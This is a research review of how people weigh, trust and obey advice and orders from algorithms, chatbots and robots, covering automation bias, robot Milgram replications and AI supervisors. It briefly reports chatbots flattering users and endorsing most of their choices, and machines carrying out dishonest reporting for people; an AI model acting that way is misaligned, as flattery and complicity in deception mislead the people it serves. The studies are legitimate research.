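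People may also judge AI advice more favorably when they don't have to act on it. A meta-analysis described in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* separates bystanders, who only evaluate advice, from decision-makers, who must accept or reject it. Bystanders showed no significant preference, while decision-makers generally preferred human advice, though less so when the decision had little personal relevance. Similarly, Qin and colleagues found weaker appreciation in people's behavior than in their stated attitudes.

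This may explain why Logg's participants favoured algorithms even though they had to give an answer and could win money for a good one. They were estimating a stranger's weight, which had no bearing on their own lives. But the advice-weighing account does not easily explain why bystanders and decision-makers differ, because advice does not become less accurate when the listener has to act on it. Decision-makers may doubt that a machine understands their circumstances. They may also want an adviser who can share the blame, which would be closer to Milgram's explanation.

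### Advice from chatbots

In most of this research, the advice was a single number from an unnamed algorithm. A chatbot can also explain its reasons and answer questions, and people ask it about problems that have no exact answer. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested whether people act on such advice. The researchers recruited 2,302 people, representative of the British population, for a 20-minute conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies and interests.

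Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. Many people apparently say they followed advice even after a casual conversation, perhaps because the advice was easy to follow or because they thought the researchers wanted to hear that they had. Nobody checked what participants had actually done. Luettgau and colleagues also report no sign of algorithm aversion, but the trial couldn't have detected any because no participant received advice from a human.

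Giving the chatbot access to participants' personal details raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. This group also reported slightly higher well-being at the follow-up than those whose chatbot lacked such details, so the advice may have suited them better. That would fit both the advice-weighing account and Qin's finding about personal treatment, though the effect is small.

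The importance of the advice made no reliable difference to whether participants followed it. More than 60% said they had followed advice that an automated rating classed as high-stakes, and Luettgau and colleagues suspect that people fail to adjust their reliance to the risk. The formula partly justifies this, because the best weight depends on who is more accurate, not on how much is at stake. But checking should increase with the stakes, since mistakes do more harm. The trial's main measure doesn't show whether people checked, because it counts someone who changed their diet on a chatbot's advice as following it whether or not they asked a doctor first.

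The researchers estimated that only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages were potentially harmful, and a filter blocked those before participants could read them. But at the follow-up, people who had discussed a personal problem felt no better than those who had discussed hobbies. In an exploratory analysis, participants were also more likely to follow a chatbot that flattered them, even though flattery is not evidence that advice is right.

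Familiarity may have a similar effect. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a language model on five consecutive days. Changes in participants' views of the model's competence and usefulness depended more on repeated use than on whether it had personal information about them. Someone who keeps trying a chatbot's suggestions may learn how good they are, but five days is a short time to find out whether advice about a friendship was sound. Still, people do not simply accept whatever a chatbot suggests. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment by Landes and colleagues (2026) in which people adopted moral advice from AI less often when it came with bad reasons.

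Thinking highly of an adviser does not always lead people to change their decisions. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, offered participants a chance to win £97 and asked how much of it they would give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Participants rated the chatbot as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by at least 0.9 standard deviations on each measure. Yet the average amounts they gave did not differ significantly: £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice.

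One likely reason is that the chatbot and the human advisers recommended much the same thing. When they suggested an amount, the average was £36.70 from the chatbot and £35.90 from people. When the same model was asked directly, without a conversation, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times, so it had apparently adapted its suggestions to the person it was talking to. Advice that mostly agrees with people also gives them little reason to change their decisions, and an automated analysis found that 87% of the chatbot advisers endorsed what the participant was doing, compared with 47% of the human advisers.

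Generosity also has no correct answer, so a chatbot's reputation for accuracy may have mattered little to people deciding how much of their own money to give away. However, the experiment cannot rule out a small effect. It compared donations after chatbot advice with donations after no advice, and the data were only 2.4 times as likely if the advice made no difference as if it did.

### Conditions that change the weight of machine advice

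Some influences on deference have little to do with accuracy. *Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) pooled 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion and found a modest average effect of 0.23. Changing the setting worked best, with an effect of 0.55. Such changes include telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and describing the task as more objective. A study by Efendić and colleagues (2020), which Qin's analysis includes, found that slow responses reduce trust in an algorithm's predictions but not in a person's.

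The table lists influences on the weight people give to machine advice, or on closely related measures such as trust and choice. An influence tracks accuracy if it leads people to rely more on the machine when the machine is the better source and less when it is not.

| Condition | Effect | Tracks accuracy? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information suggests that the adviser is good | Raises | Yes, if the information is true | Bailey and colleagues, on advisers in general |
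| Good advice follows an early mistake | Raises | Yes | Leffrang and colleagues |
| The advice comes with bad reasons | Lowers | Yes, if bad reasons go with bad advice | Landes and colleagues |
| The machine seems more capable, and personal treatment unnecessary | Raises | Partly | Qin and colleagues |
| The machine has the user's personal details | Raises slightly | Partly, if the advice fits better | Luettgau and colleagues |
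| The user has seen the machine make mistakes | Lowers | Partly; people also reject machines that outperform humans | Dietvorst and colleagues |
| The user is an expert | Lowers | Partly; the experts tested lost accuracy | Logg and colleagues |
| The same advice carries the label "algorithm" | Raises | No | Logg and colleagues |
| The alternative is the user's own judgement, not another person's | Lowers | No, where it reflects overconfidence | Logg and colleagues |
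| The user can slightly change the output | Raises | No | Dietvorst and colleagues |
| The user has to act on the advice | Lowers | No | American Marketing Association |
| The chatbot flatters the user | Raises | No | Luettgau and colleagues |
| The machine responds slowly | Lowers | No, unless speed reflects quality | Efendić and colleagues |

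## Whether people can tell good machine advice from bad

If people follow advice because they judge it likely to be right, they should follow right advice more often than wrong advice. To do that, they need some way of judging each recommendation, not just a good opinion of the machine.

### Advice on used-car prices

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested whether people can tell good machine advice from bad with 240 adults in Germany and Austria who had bought or evaluated a used car. Each participant looked at 16 real listings, with photographs, specifications and an asking price, and decided whether the price was reasonable or too high. They saw the verdict of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 next to each listing. Three car experts had supplied the correct answers, and the researchers chose the listings so that the model was right about 75% of them.

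Participants were only slightly able to tell right advice from wrong, rejecting 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice. Rejections of right advice still made up more of the total (20.8% of all trials, compared with 9.7% for wrong advice) because right advice was three times as common.

The question had only two possible answers, so every time participants overrode the model, they either corrected a mistake or introduced one. The corrections added 9.7 percentage points to their accuracy and the new mistakes took away 20.8, leaving them right 63.9% of the time. They would have scored 75% by accepting every verdict without looking at the car. This is a common result. Mishra and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone.

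The participants were in four groups of 60. One group saw only the model's overall verdict. A second also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and the specifications alone, a third saw the overall verdict with a written explanation, and a fourth saw all of these. Mishra and colleagues expected the extra information to help people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. Participants who saw everything followed more of the right advice than those who saw only the overall verdict (77.4% against 67.8%), but rejected less of the wrong advice (35.4% against 43.8%).

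Signal detection theory, a method psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, can separate better judgement from a greater willingness to say yes. It first converts each percentage into a *z*-score, the matching number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. For example, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The two quantities are then

discrimination (*d*′) = *z*(share of right advice followed) − *z*(share of wrong advice followed)

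readiness to accept = half the sum of the same two *z*-scores

A person who follows right and wrong advice equally often has a *d*′ of 0, however much advice they follow. Ben, the invented user who accepted 70 of 80 right answers and 10 of 20 wrong ones, has a *d*′ of 1.15.

| What participants saw | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Discrimination (*d*′) | Readiness to accept | Final accuracy |
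|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 67.8% | 56.2% | 0.31 | 0.31 | 61.8% |
| Verdict and separate assessments | 72.1% | 63.6% | 0.24 | 0.47 | 63.1% |
| Verdict and explanation | 71.9% | 60.0% | 0.33 | 0.42 | 63.9% |
| All of these | 77.4% | 64.6% | 0.38 | 0.56 | 66.9% |

These scores are only illustrative, because they pool different people's answers about different cars. Still, readiness to accept nearly doubled between the first row and the last, while discrimination barely changed. Each group responded to wrong advice only 240 times, so chance could easily explain a rise from 0.31 to 0.38. Accuracy improved because participants deferred more often to a model that was better at the task than they were. If the model had been worse than they were, the same displays would probably have lowered their accuracy.

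Even the small positive scores do not prove that anyone scrutinised the advice. Mishra and colleagues did not ask participants for an answer before showing them the advice, so they could not tell whether people followed the model or happened to agree with it. A person who ignored the model and judged 56% of the prices correctly would also have a *d*′ of about 0.3.

The separate assessments had most of their effect on cars where the two agreed. When participants could see that agreement, they followed right advice more often (80.0%, up from 70.8%) and rejected wrong advice less often (25.0%, down from 37.5%). When the assessments conflicted, seeing them made almost no difference. Agreement didn't indicate whether the advice was right, because Mishra and colleagues had fixed the model's accuracy at 75% whether the assessments agreed or conflicted. Participants had no way to know that, and two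 sources that agree are usually more likely to be right, although here both assessments came from the same model and could share its errors. The result is consistent with the advice-weighing account, in which people respond to how accurate advice seems.

Other attempts to help people tell good advice from bad have had mixed results. Raees and Papangelis count seven experiments in their review in which a change to the system or its presentation helped people rely on it appropriately, five in which it made matters worse, and six in which it had no clear effect.

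### What feedback changes

The car buyers never learned which of their answers were right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examined how much that matters. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The researchers had secretly told the assistant which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, the assistant was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

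In the third experiment, with 420 students, the assistant used the fifth question to try to talk participants out of an answer they had gotten right and were very confident in (95% on average). Among participants who saw the right answer after each conversation, 67% gave in to an assistant that had been right four times, and 21% gave in to one that had been wrong four times. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

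People who could see the assistant's record therefore used it, as the advice-weighing account predicts. But the record also misled them. Two-thirds of those whose assistant had been right so far abandoned a correct answer they had been almost sure of. They were judging the source, and had little success in judging that particular piece of advice.

An exploratory analysis of the first four conversations gives a more favourable picture. Among participants who received no feedback and disagreed with the assistant, 81% adopted its answer when it argued for the right one and 48% when it argued for the wrong one, a *d*′ of about 0.9. Because the figures cover only disagreements, participants could not have achieved this score by ignoring the assistant. When it stated an answer without discussing it, 25% adopted the right answer and 32% the wrong one, so participants must have learned something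 from the discussion. But their doubts about one answer did not make them warier of the next. Without feedback, they relied heavily on the assistant from the start and did not become more sceptical of the one that was always wrong.

Outside the laboratory, feedback is often late or missing. A police officer who arrests someone based on a facial recognition match may never learn whether the match was correct.

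Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, also found that people judged advice better when they received feedback. Participants solved seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer, and they could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. On randomly selected puzzles, hidden instructions made the chatbot give the tempting wrong answer with a confident explanation.

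In the first experiment, which had 359 participants, those with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they accepted 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

The 79.8% overstates how often the chatbot misled people, because many would have given the same wrong answers anyway. People without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those who had one solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Wrong answers therefore still had a large effect, lowering the share of puzzles solved by about 14 percentage points overall, or by about 27 points on the puzzles where people consulted the chatbot, assuming that it made no difference when they did not. But the experiment did not observe how closely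 anyone examined the answers, so it cannot distinguish people who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing from those who copied the answer without thinking.

In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some of their 450 participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them after each puzzle whether they had solved it. These participants rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and accepted slightly more of the right advice (92.2% against 87.6%). By the same rough calculation, *d*′ was about 1.2 with payment and feedback and 0.3 without. These participants were better at telling right advice from wrong, whereas the car buyers had become more likely to accept advice in general.

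Payment and feedback came together, so either could have caused the effect. Feedback could teach participants that the chatbot was unreliable, but not which of its answers were wrong, because those varied at random. The same participants also did much better on a puzzle without the chatbot (64.2% correct against 42.4%). They were probably thinking harder about the puzzles, and a person who has worked out the answer can easily see when the chatbot's is wrong.

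### Doctors and erroneous advice

Experts might do better, but few researchers have tested them. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices. Medicine is an exception, and researchers there usually study the problem as automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without adequate checking.

NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a randomised trial that first appeared in 2025 as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour course in using AI, worked through six invented cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. One group received suggestions without errors, while the other received suggestions to which the researchers had added serious clinical mistakes. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted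 ChatGPT, and those exposed to the mistakes scored significantly lower for diagnostic reasoning.

The trial shows that bad advice could still mislead doctors who had taken the course. It can't show how much the bad advice lowered their scores, because there was no group without suggestions. Part of the gap between the two groups may have come from good advice raising the other group's scores. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did include a baseline without AI support. Correct AI support made accurate decisions much more likely, and incorrect support reduced accuracy significantly below that baseline.

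Experience helps people resist bad machine advice, but even very experienced people are often misled. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

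These radiologists may have sensibly weighed the advice by its record. A standard rule for estimating a source's reliability adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to its record. By that rule, someone who knows nothing else about a source and sees it succeed ten times out of ten can reasonably expect it to be right about 92% of the time. The system was then right only 70% of the time. But the most experienced readers presumably saw the same record and still caught far more of the errors, so knowledge of mammograms must have mattered too.

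A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors a mix of sound and flawed advice. Those who saw information about the model's accuracy and a reliability rating for each case scored higher. This suggests that the doctors missed some errors because they lacked a useful warning, not because they had stopped caring about the answer.

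### Why people accept wrong advice

One proposed reason is that checking takes effort. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, cite work by Vasconcelos and colleagues showing that people rely on AI less when checking its recommendation takes less effort than doing the task themselves. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that automation bias increases as AI output becomes harder to verify. This fits the advice-weighing account, in which people skip a check when the effort outweighs the likely benefit.

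When Shaw and Nave gave people 30 seconds for each puzzle, they consulted the chatbot slightly less often (on 49.9% of puzzles, compared with 53.9% without a limit). The time limit did not reliably change how well they told its right answers from its wrong ones. Time pressure should have increased reliance by making careful thought harder, but consulting a chatbot takes time too, so the short deadline may have made both harder.

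Fluent wording is another possible cause. A person who explains something clearly often understands it, but a language model can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. If people treat fluency as a sign of accuracy, they are still weighing the advice, but with a clue that is no longer reliable. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this explanation plausible but found no study that had tested it directly.

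The experiments by Jones and colleagues provide indirect evidence. In the third, the assistant persuaded 42% of participants on the final question when it could argue its case and 17% when it only stated an answer. But the arguments contained reasons as well as fluent sentences, so their style may not explain the difference. The fourth experiment compared an assistant based on GPT-5 with human advisers, whose messages were about a quarter as long. On the final question, the AI persuaded people of true answers 78% of the time and false ones 63% of the time. For human advisers, the figures were 65% and 33%. The gap between true and false answers was smaller for the AI, which may mean that people find its falsehoods harder to detect, but the difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant.

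People may accept fewer wrong answers when an AI expresses uncertainty. Welzel and Vincent cite a study by Kim and colleagues that found this effect, though it depended on the phrase the AI used.

People may also accept wrong advice because they see it before forming an opinion of their own, and so have nothing to compare it with. This could have contributed to the results for used cars and for the puzzles, where participants did not have to commit to an answer first, but no comparison in these experiments isolates the effect. In the research by Jones and colleagues, everyone gave a first answer. That alone offered little protection, but being confident in the answer helped. In the third experiment, each extra ten points of initial confidence reduced the odds of giving in by about a quarter. It makes sense to resist advice more when confident, provided that the confidence reflects real knowledge.

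The rarity of errors can make accepting them reasonable. Signal detection theory describes a person as comparing the evidence for and against each recommendation with a threshold, and rejecting the advice if the evidence falls below it. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the threshold that produces the most correct decisions is

best threshold = ln(share of advice that is wrong / share that is right) / *d*′

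The threshold is zero when half the advice is wrong, and becomes more lenient as errors become rarer. If a quarter of the advice is wrong, someone with a *d*′ of 1, which is higher than the car buyers' *d*′, does best by rejecting only about 27% of the errors, along with 5% of the right advice. If 2% is wrong, they should reject fewer than one error in a thousand, because almost every objection would be a false alarm. Given their lower *d*′, the car buyers should have accepted almost all the advice even from a model that was wrong a quarter of the time.

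The best threshold also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If accepting a wrong recommendation did 49 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the person whose advice is wrong 2% of the time should return to a threshold of zero, which catches 69% of the errors but also rejects 31% of the right advice. A doctor deciding whether to rule out cancer may face harms this unequal.

The rarity of errors can't fully explain why people accept bad advice. The chatbot in the puzzle experiments was wrong about half the time, and one of the assistants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues was wrong every time, yet people without feedback still accepted much of their advice. The mammogram experiment shows that radiologists accept errors after a run of successes, but it did not include a group whose system made mistakes from the start.

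### Following advice despite reasons to doubt it

Most of these explanations describe people judging advice with poor information or little time. It is harder to explain why people follow a source they have good reason to think unreliable.

In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, 61% of participants accepted an assistant's answer to a fifth question after four conversations in which it was always wrong, even though they got feedback after each one. Participants afterwards rated the assistant as often incorrect (5.6 on a seven-point scale). The researchers had picked a fifth question on which these participants had very little confidence, and estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. But the question had only two possible answers, so anyone who had judged the assistant by its record should have suspected that the other answer was right.

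The group had only 37 people, and four errors do not prove that a fifth will follow. The participants may also have been judging the assistant's arguments and neglecting its record. In the third experiment, when people had learned that an assistant was always wrong, 21% gave in after a conversation with it, compared with 6% when it just stated its answer. People who find an argument convincing are still using their judgement, even if they would have done better to consider the assistant's record.

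A robot that gave almost no reasons was also very persuasive. UC Merced's *Study* (2024) describes two experiments, led by the cognitive scientist Colin Holbrook, in which people controlled a simulated armed drone. Participants saw photographs of eight targets marked as allies or enemies, each for less than a second. One target then reappeared without its mark, and the participant decided whether to fire a missile. After this first choice, a robot gave its opinion, with remarks such as "I think this image had an ally symbol", and the participant could change the decision.

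The robot's opinions were random, but participants changed their minds about two-thirds of the time when it disagreed with them. Their first choices were right about 70% of the time and their final choices about 50%, no better than chance. They had seen pictures of civilians killed in drone strikes, and their interview answers indicated that they took the task seriously.

Changing an answer to match an adviser's makes sense only if the adviser's is more likely to be right. Participants were unsure of what they had seen, and nobody told them whether their decisions were correct, so they could not discover that the robot was guessing. But the researchers had warned them that it had limited abilities and could be wrong. Participants would have needed to believe that such a machine was usually better than they were at a task they got right 70% of the time to justify switching so often.

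Some may have believed that, in which case they weighed the advice but badly misjudged its accuracy. Others may have given in because the robot kept commenting on their choice, regardless of how well they thought it could see. A human-like appearance made only a marginal difference, and people also changed their minds about two-thirds of the time when the robot looked nothing like a person. If they were yielding to social pressure, that pressure did not depend much on the robot having a human face or body.

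## Whether people obey machines as authorities

Participants in the drone experiment could suppose that the robot had seen the target more clearly than they had. A machine has no such advantage when it tells someone to keep giving shocks or continue a pointless clerical job, because knowing more does not settle whether the person should. If people comply anyway, they must be responding to more than the machine's expected accuracy.

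### A robot in the Experimenter's place

Grzyb and Dolinski, with the psychologist Konrad Maj, repeated Milgram's experiment at SWPS University in Poland with a robot giving the instructions. Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to* describes the results for 40 people, 20 instructed by the robot and 20 by a professor. As in the group's other experiments, the series ended at the tenth switch, or 150 volts. In each group, 18 of the 20 participants (90%) pressed all ten switches. The two who refused the professor stopped at the seventh and ninth switches, and the two who refused the robot both stopped at the eighth.

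The match between the two groups is weak evidence that their true rates are the same. With 20 people in each group, they could easily differ by 20 percentage points in either direction. The short series could also hide a difference, since most people finish it anyway. The British Psychological Society describes an earlier Polish replication with a human experimenter in which 90% also finished.

It is also unclear whose authority the participants accepted. They had come to a university for a study run by psychologists, and the robot followed the psychologists' script. They could reasonably assume that the psychologists had approved each instruction and would step in if the robot malfunctioned. *Designing Authoritative Presence in Social Robots*, by Chang, Rea and colleagues, distinguishes authority that people attribute to a robot itself from authority that it borrows from a person or an organisation.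 The Polish experiment can't separate the two. Milgram's recorded instructions raise the same difficulty, because we wouldn't describe the Teachers who followed them as obeying the tape recorder itself.

One way to test whether people obey a robot itself or the person behind it is to vary how much control a person has over the robot. In 2015, Geiskkovitch and colleagues compared an autonomous robot with a remote-controlled one, using a boring task in place of the shocks. Participants protested less to the autonomous robot, and its autonomy had no clear effect on how many obeyed. If people had complied only because they sensed a human operator, fewer should have obeyed the autonomous robot. But the experiment had just 32 participants, and even the autonomous robot belonged to the people running the laboratory, so participants may still have been obeying them.

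### Tedious work under a robot

Researchers at the University of Manitoba wanted a version of Milgram's procedure that spared participants the distress of seeming to hurt someone, so they used a boring task instead. According to the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014), participants changed the extensions of image files from .jpg to .png for up to 80 minutes, supposedly to produce data for a machine learning system. The researchers told them three times that they could leave whenever they felt they had done enough.

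In the first experiment, by Cormier and colleagues in 2013, the batches grew from 10 files to 50, 100, 500, 1,000 and finally 5,000. The experimenter, introduced as Jim, was a man for some participants and a small humanoid robot for others. Both urged reluctant participants on with prods modelled on Milgram's. With the man, 86% kept going until time ran out, compared with 46% with the robot. Later versions replaced the humanoid with a disc-shaped robot (38%) or a computer server with lights and sounds (50%), so a human-like body seems to have mattered little.

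Vice reports that participants also complained more crudely to the robot than to the man, sometimes swearing, although 76% considered it a legitimate authority. Some participants realised that an operator in another room was controlling it.

The awkwardness account predicts this. But the 46% does not measure how many people the robot persuaded to stay, because the experiment had no group that worked without prods. Some participants might have gone on for 80 minutes anyway because they thought the data were useful. Milgram did have a comparison group, in which Teachers chose the shock level themselves.

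Haring and colleagues came closer by measuring how long participants continued after asking to stop. Participants searched blurry radar images for military targets while a coach, either a person or a robot, urged them to keep practising. Civilians continued for an average of 21.5 minutes with a human coach and less than 10 minutes with a robot. Military cadets averaged 27.6 minutes with a person and between about 8 and 11 minutes with the various robots. The cadets continued longer than the civilians for the human coach, but there is no sign that they did so for the robots. If living under a strict chain of command had trained them to obey whatever occupies a position of authority, as Milgram's theory suggests, they should have continued longer for the robots too.

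A larger robot was obeyed more often in Poland. *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance* (Maj, Grzyb and colleagues, 2025) used the file-renaming task with Pepper, a humanoid robot with a screen on its chest, and found that 63% of participants obeyed it, while 75% obeyed a human. The supervisor offered verbal encouragement whenever a participant paused for more than ten seconds. According to SWPS University, people renamed an average of 355 files under the human, at 23 seconds per file, and 224 under Pepper, at 82 seconds per file. The time per file more than tripled while output fell by only 37%, a mismatch probably caused by a few people who renamed hardly any files and so raised the average time. Even so, some of those who counted as obedient may have defied the supervisor by staying in their seats without doing much work.

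People sometimes obey machines as readily as they obey humans, even outside the shock experiments. Schneeberger and colleagues gave participants up to 18 increasingly embarrassing tasks, such as galloping like a horse and dancing the chicken dance. The instructions came over a screen from either a person on a video call or an animated character. With each kind of instructor, about 45% of participants completed all the tasks, and participants reported similar stress and shame. This fits poorly with the view that people obey humans more because refusing a human feels rude. However, the video call may have removed much of the pressure that a person exerts in the same room.

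### Unethical instructions from an AI supervisor

Four online experiments, with 1,701 participants in all, went beyond harmless tasks like renaming files and tested whether people would treat someone else unfairly because an AI supervisor told them to. In the first, 491 people played a human resources officer at a company in financial trouble. They had to recommend a pay cut of up to $5,000 for Jamie Williams, a single parent with a two-year-old child and a salary of $38,500. After they named a figure, their supervisor instructed them to make it $4,151, saying that single parents were likely to miss more work. They then made a final recommendation.

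Half of the participants had a supervisor called Alex Davie, a senior human resources specialist, and the other half had CompNet, an AI program. Both supervisors held the same place in the organisational chart and would decide on the participant's promotions and pay rises. The researchers measured how far participants moved from their first figure towards the one the supervisor instructed them to use. This is the same measure as the weight of advice.

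| Experiment | Human supervisor | AI supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay cut, written instruction | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 2. Pay cut, spoken instruction | 0.37 | 0.27, whether or not the AI could supposedly feel emotions |
| 3. Pay cut, spoken instruction | 0.42 if described as empathetic and far-sighted; 0.26 if described as neither | 0.27 |
| 4. Bonus for a real partner | 0.40 | 0.29 |

People followed human supervisors further than machines in all four experiments, except for the unfeeling and short-sighted human supervisor in the third. The differences were small, between 0.24 and 0.29 standard deviations in the three experiments that used an ordinary human supervisor.

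Participants in the fourth experiment believed real money was at stake. They recommended a bonus for a partner described as an unemployed single parent, and the supervisor told them to offer 8 cents when the average was 50. But participants could also earn up to 20 cents by correctly predicting the partner's performance, so some may have treated the instruction as a forecast. The earlier experiments involved no real victim, but they are better evidence about authority because they asked for an unfair pay cut, which had no correct size for participants to predict.

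Participants did not obey either kind of supervisor much. In the experiments that Bailey and colleagues pooled, the average weight of advice was 0.39, even though those advisers had no power over anyone's salary. The comparison is only rough, because participants here may have given the instructions less weight out of dislike for what they were asked to do. Still, it suggests that few of them let either supervisor decide for them.

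The researchers think that people followed the AI less because they saw less of a mind in it, that is, less ability to plan, think and feel. In the first experiment, ratings of the supervisor's mind statistically accounted for much of the difference in obedience. The later experiments, designed to test this explanation, support it only partly. In the second, describing the AI as able to feel emotions and giving it a human-sounding voice raised its mind rating from 2.5 to 3.3, but people followed it exactly as far as before. In the third, people gave the less thoughtful human a higher mind rating than the AI (3.6 against 2.7) but did not obey the human more.

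Describing the human supervisor as empathetic and far-sighted did make people follow him further. But a manager who can't plan ahead or think things through is also a worse judge of pay, so participants may have been giving less weight to a poor adviser. Perceived mind may matter only above a level the AI never reached, or people may treat it as a sign of competence.

An exploratory analysis of the first experiment bears more directly on Milgram. Participants who said they usually obey their superiors without question showed the largest gap between the two supervisors, following the AI much less than the human. Contrary to what Milgram's theory suggests, people with the strongest habit of obeying seem to have reserved it for other people.

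### Whether people think a machine has the right to lead

CompNet's place in the organisational chart gave it formal power, but participants may not have accepted that power as legitimate. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't People Follow Robot Leaders?*, tested whether legitimacy affects compliance in three experiments with 431 people. Participants made uncertain choices about allocating resources, while a robot or human leader controlled the final decision and the bonuses. The first two experiments gave some participants a reason to think the leader deserved the role, because it was competent or had been chosen fairly, and gave others a reason to think it did not. Participants complied more with a robot whose power seemed legitimate.

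In the third experiment, nobody explained why the leader was in charge. Participants considered the robot less legitimate than the human and complied with it less, and the difference in legitimacy accounted for the difference in compliance.

These results could explain why robots in charge have more influence in some experiments than in others. But a competent leader is more likely to be right, so the advice-weighing account also predicts part of the effect. A fair selection procedure gives people less reason to expect accuracy than competence does, so it is the better test of legitimacy. According to a review on the CHI 2026 map, a website that assesses papers from a leading conference on human-computer interaction, the experiments ran online with a virtual robot, and the attempts to change its legitimacy were fairly weak.

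Giving a robot more authority can even make people less likely to accept its suggestions. In an experiment with 32 people, Shane Saunderson and Goldie Nejat had the humanoid robot Pepper offer help with memory and attention tasks. According to the University of Toronto's *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive*, Pepper appeared to some participants as the experimenter, with control over rewards and penalties, and to others as an assistant to a human experimenter. People accepted more of its suggestions when it was an assistant. Saunderson suggests that they did not see a robot as one of their own or as entitled to give orders.

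Tall people tend to be more persuasive than short ones, but *A Matter of Height* (Faber, Grishko and colleagues, 2025) found the reverse for a robot that looked nothing like a person. More participants agreed to volunteer for a tedious task when the robot was short.

However, *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) reviews earlier research on compliance with robots and calls the findings on authority mixed. It cites an experiment in which participants worked with a person and a robot, and whichever had authority influenced them more. People therefore seem able to accept a robot in charge, but giving it a title does not reliably persuade them to.

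### Blame and dishonest advice

None of the experiments with AI supervisors tested Milgram's claim that people obey because they stop feeling responsible. The four experiments on pay and bonuses examined other possible explanations: perceived mind, prejudice, fear of revenge, and expectations about future dealings with the supervisor.

The theory could still explain why people followed the AI less. People generally hold something morally responsible only if they think it has a mind, so they may find it hard to blame a program. An employee ordered to cut a single parent's pay may find "the computer decided" a less convincing excuse than "the manager decided", even in private. But if so, an AI that seemed to have more of a mind should have been easier to blame and therefore easier to obey, and in the second experiment it was not.

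Experiments on cheating offer a more direct comparison, because a person who lies for money has an obvious reason to want someone to share the blame. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2024), participants rolled a die in private and earned more for reporting higher numbers. Beforehand, they read advice from a person or a language model that encouraged either honesty or dishonesty. Advice to be dishonest increased cheating, but advice to be honest did not reduce it. The language model's advice had the same effect as the human's, even when participants knew its source.

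If people needed an adviser who could take the blame, the human's advice should have made them cheat more than the machine's did. Perhaps they can shift blame to a machine as easily as to a person. It is at least as likely that they didn't need to shift blame at all, because the advice reminded them that they could cheat or made cheating seem normal. People followed dishonest advice, which paid, more than honest advice. This favours the second explanation and looks more like taking an excuse than obeying an authority.

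In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, published in *Nature*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) also used die rolls, but let participants have a machine report the results for them. About 95% of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with fewer than a fifth when they could set the machine a general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit. Setting a goal let them ask for profit without explicitly telling the machine to lie.

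This suggests that people behave worse when a machine performs the dishonest act for them. But Köbis's participants were delegating to the machine, not deferring to it. They chose the goal and the machine carried it out, so they were in the position of Milgram's Experimenter rather than his Teacher. The result shows that people use machines to distance themselves from their own decisions, but not that they feel less responsible when they carry out a machine's decisions.

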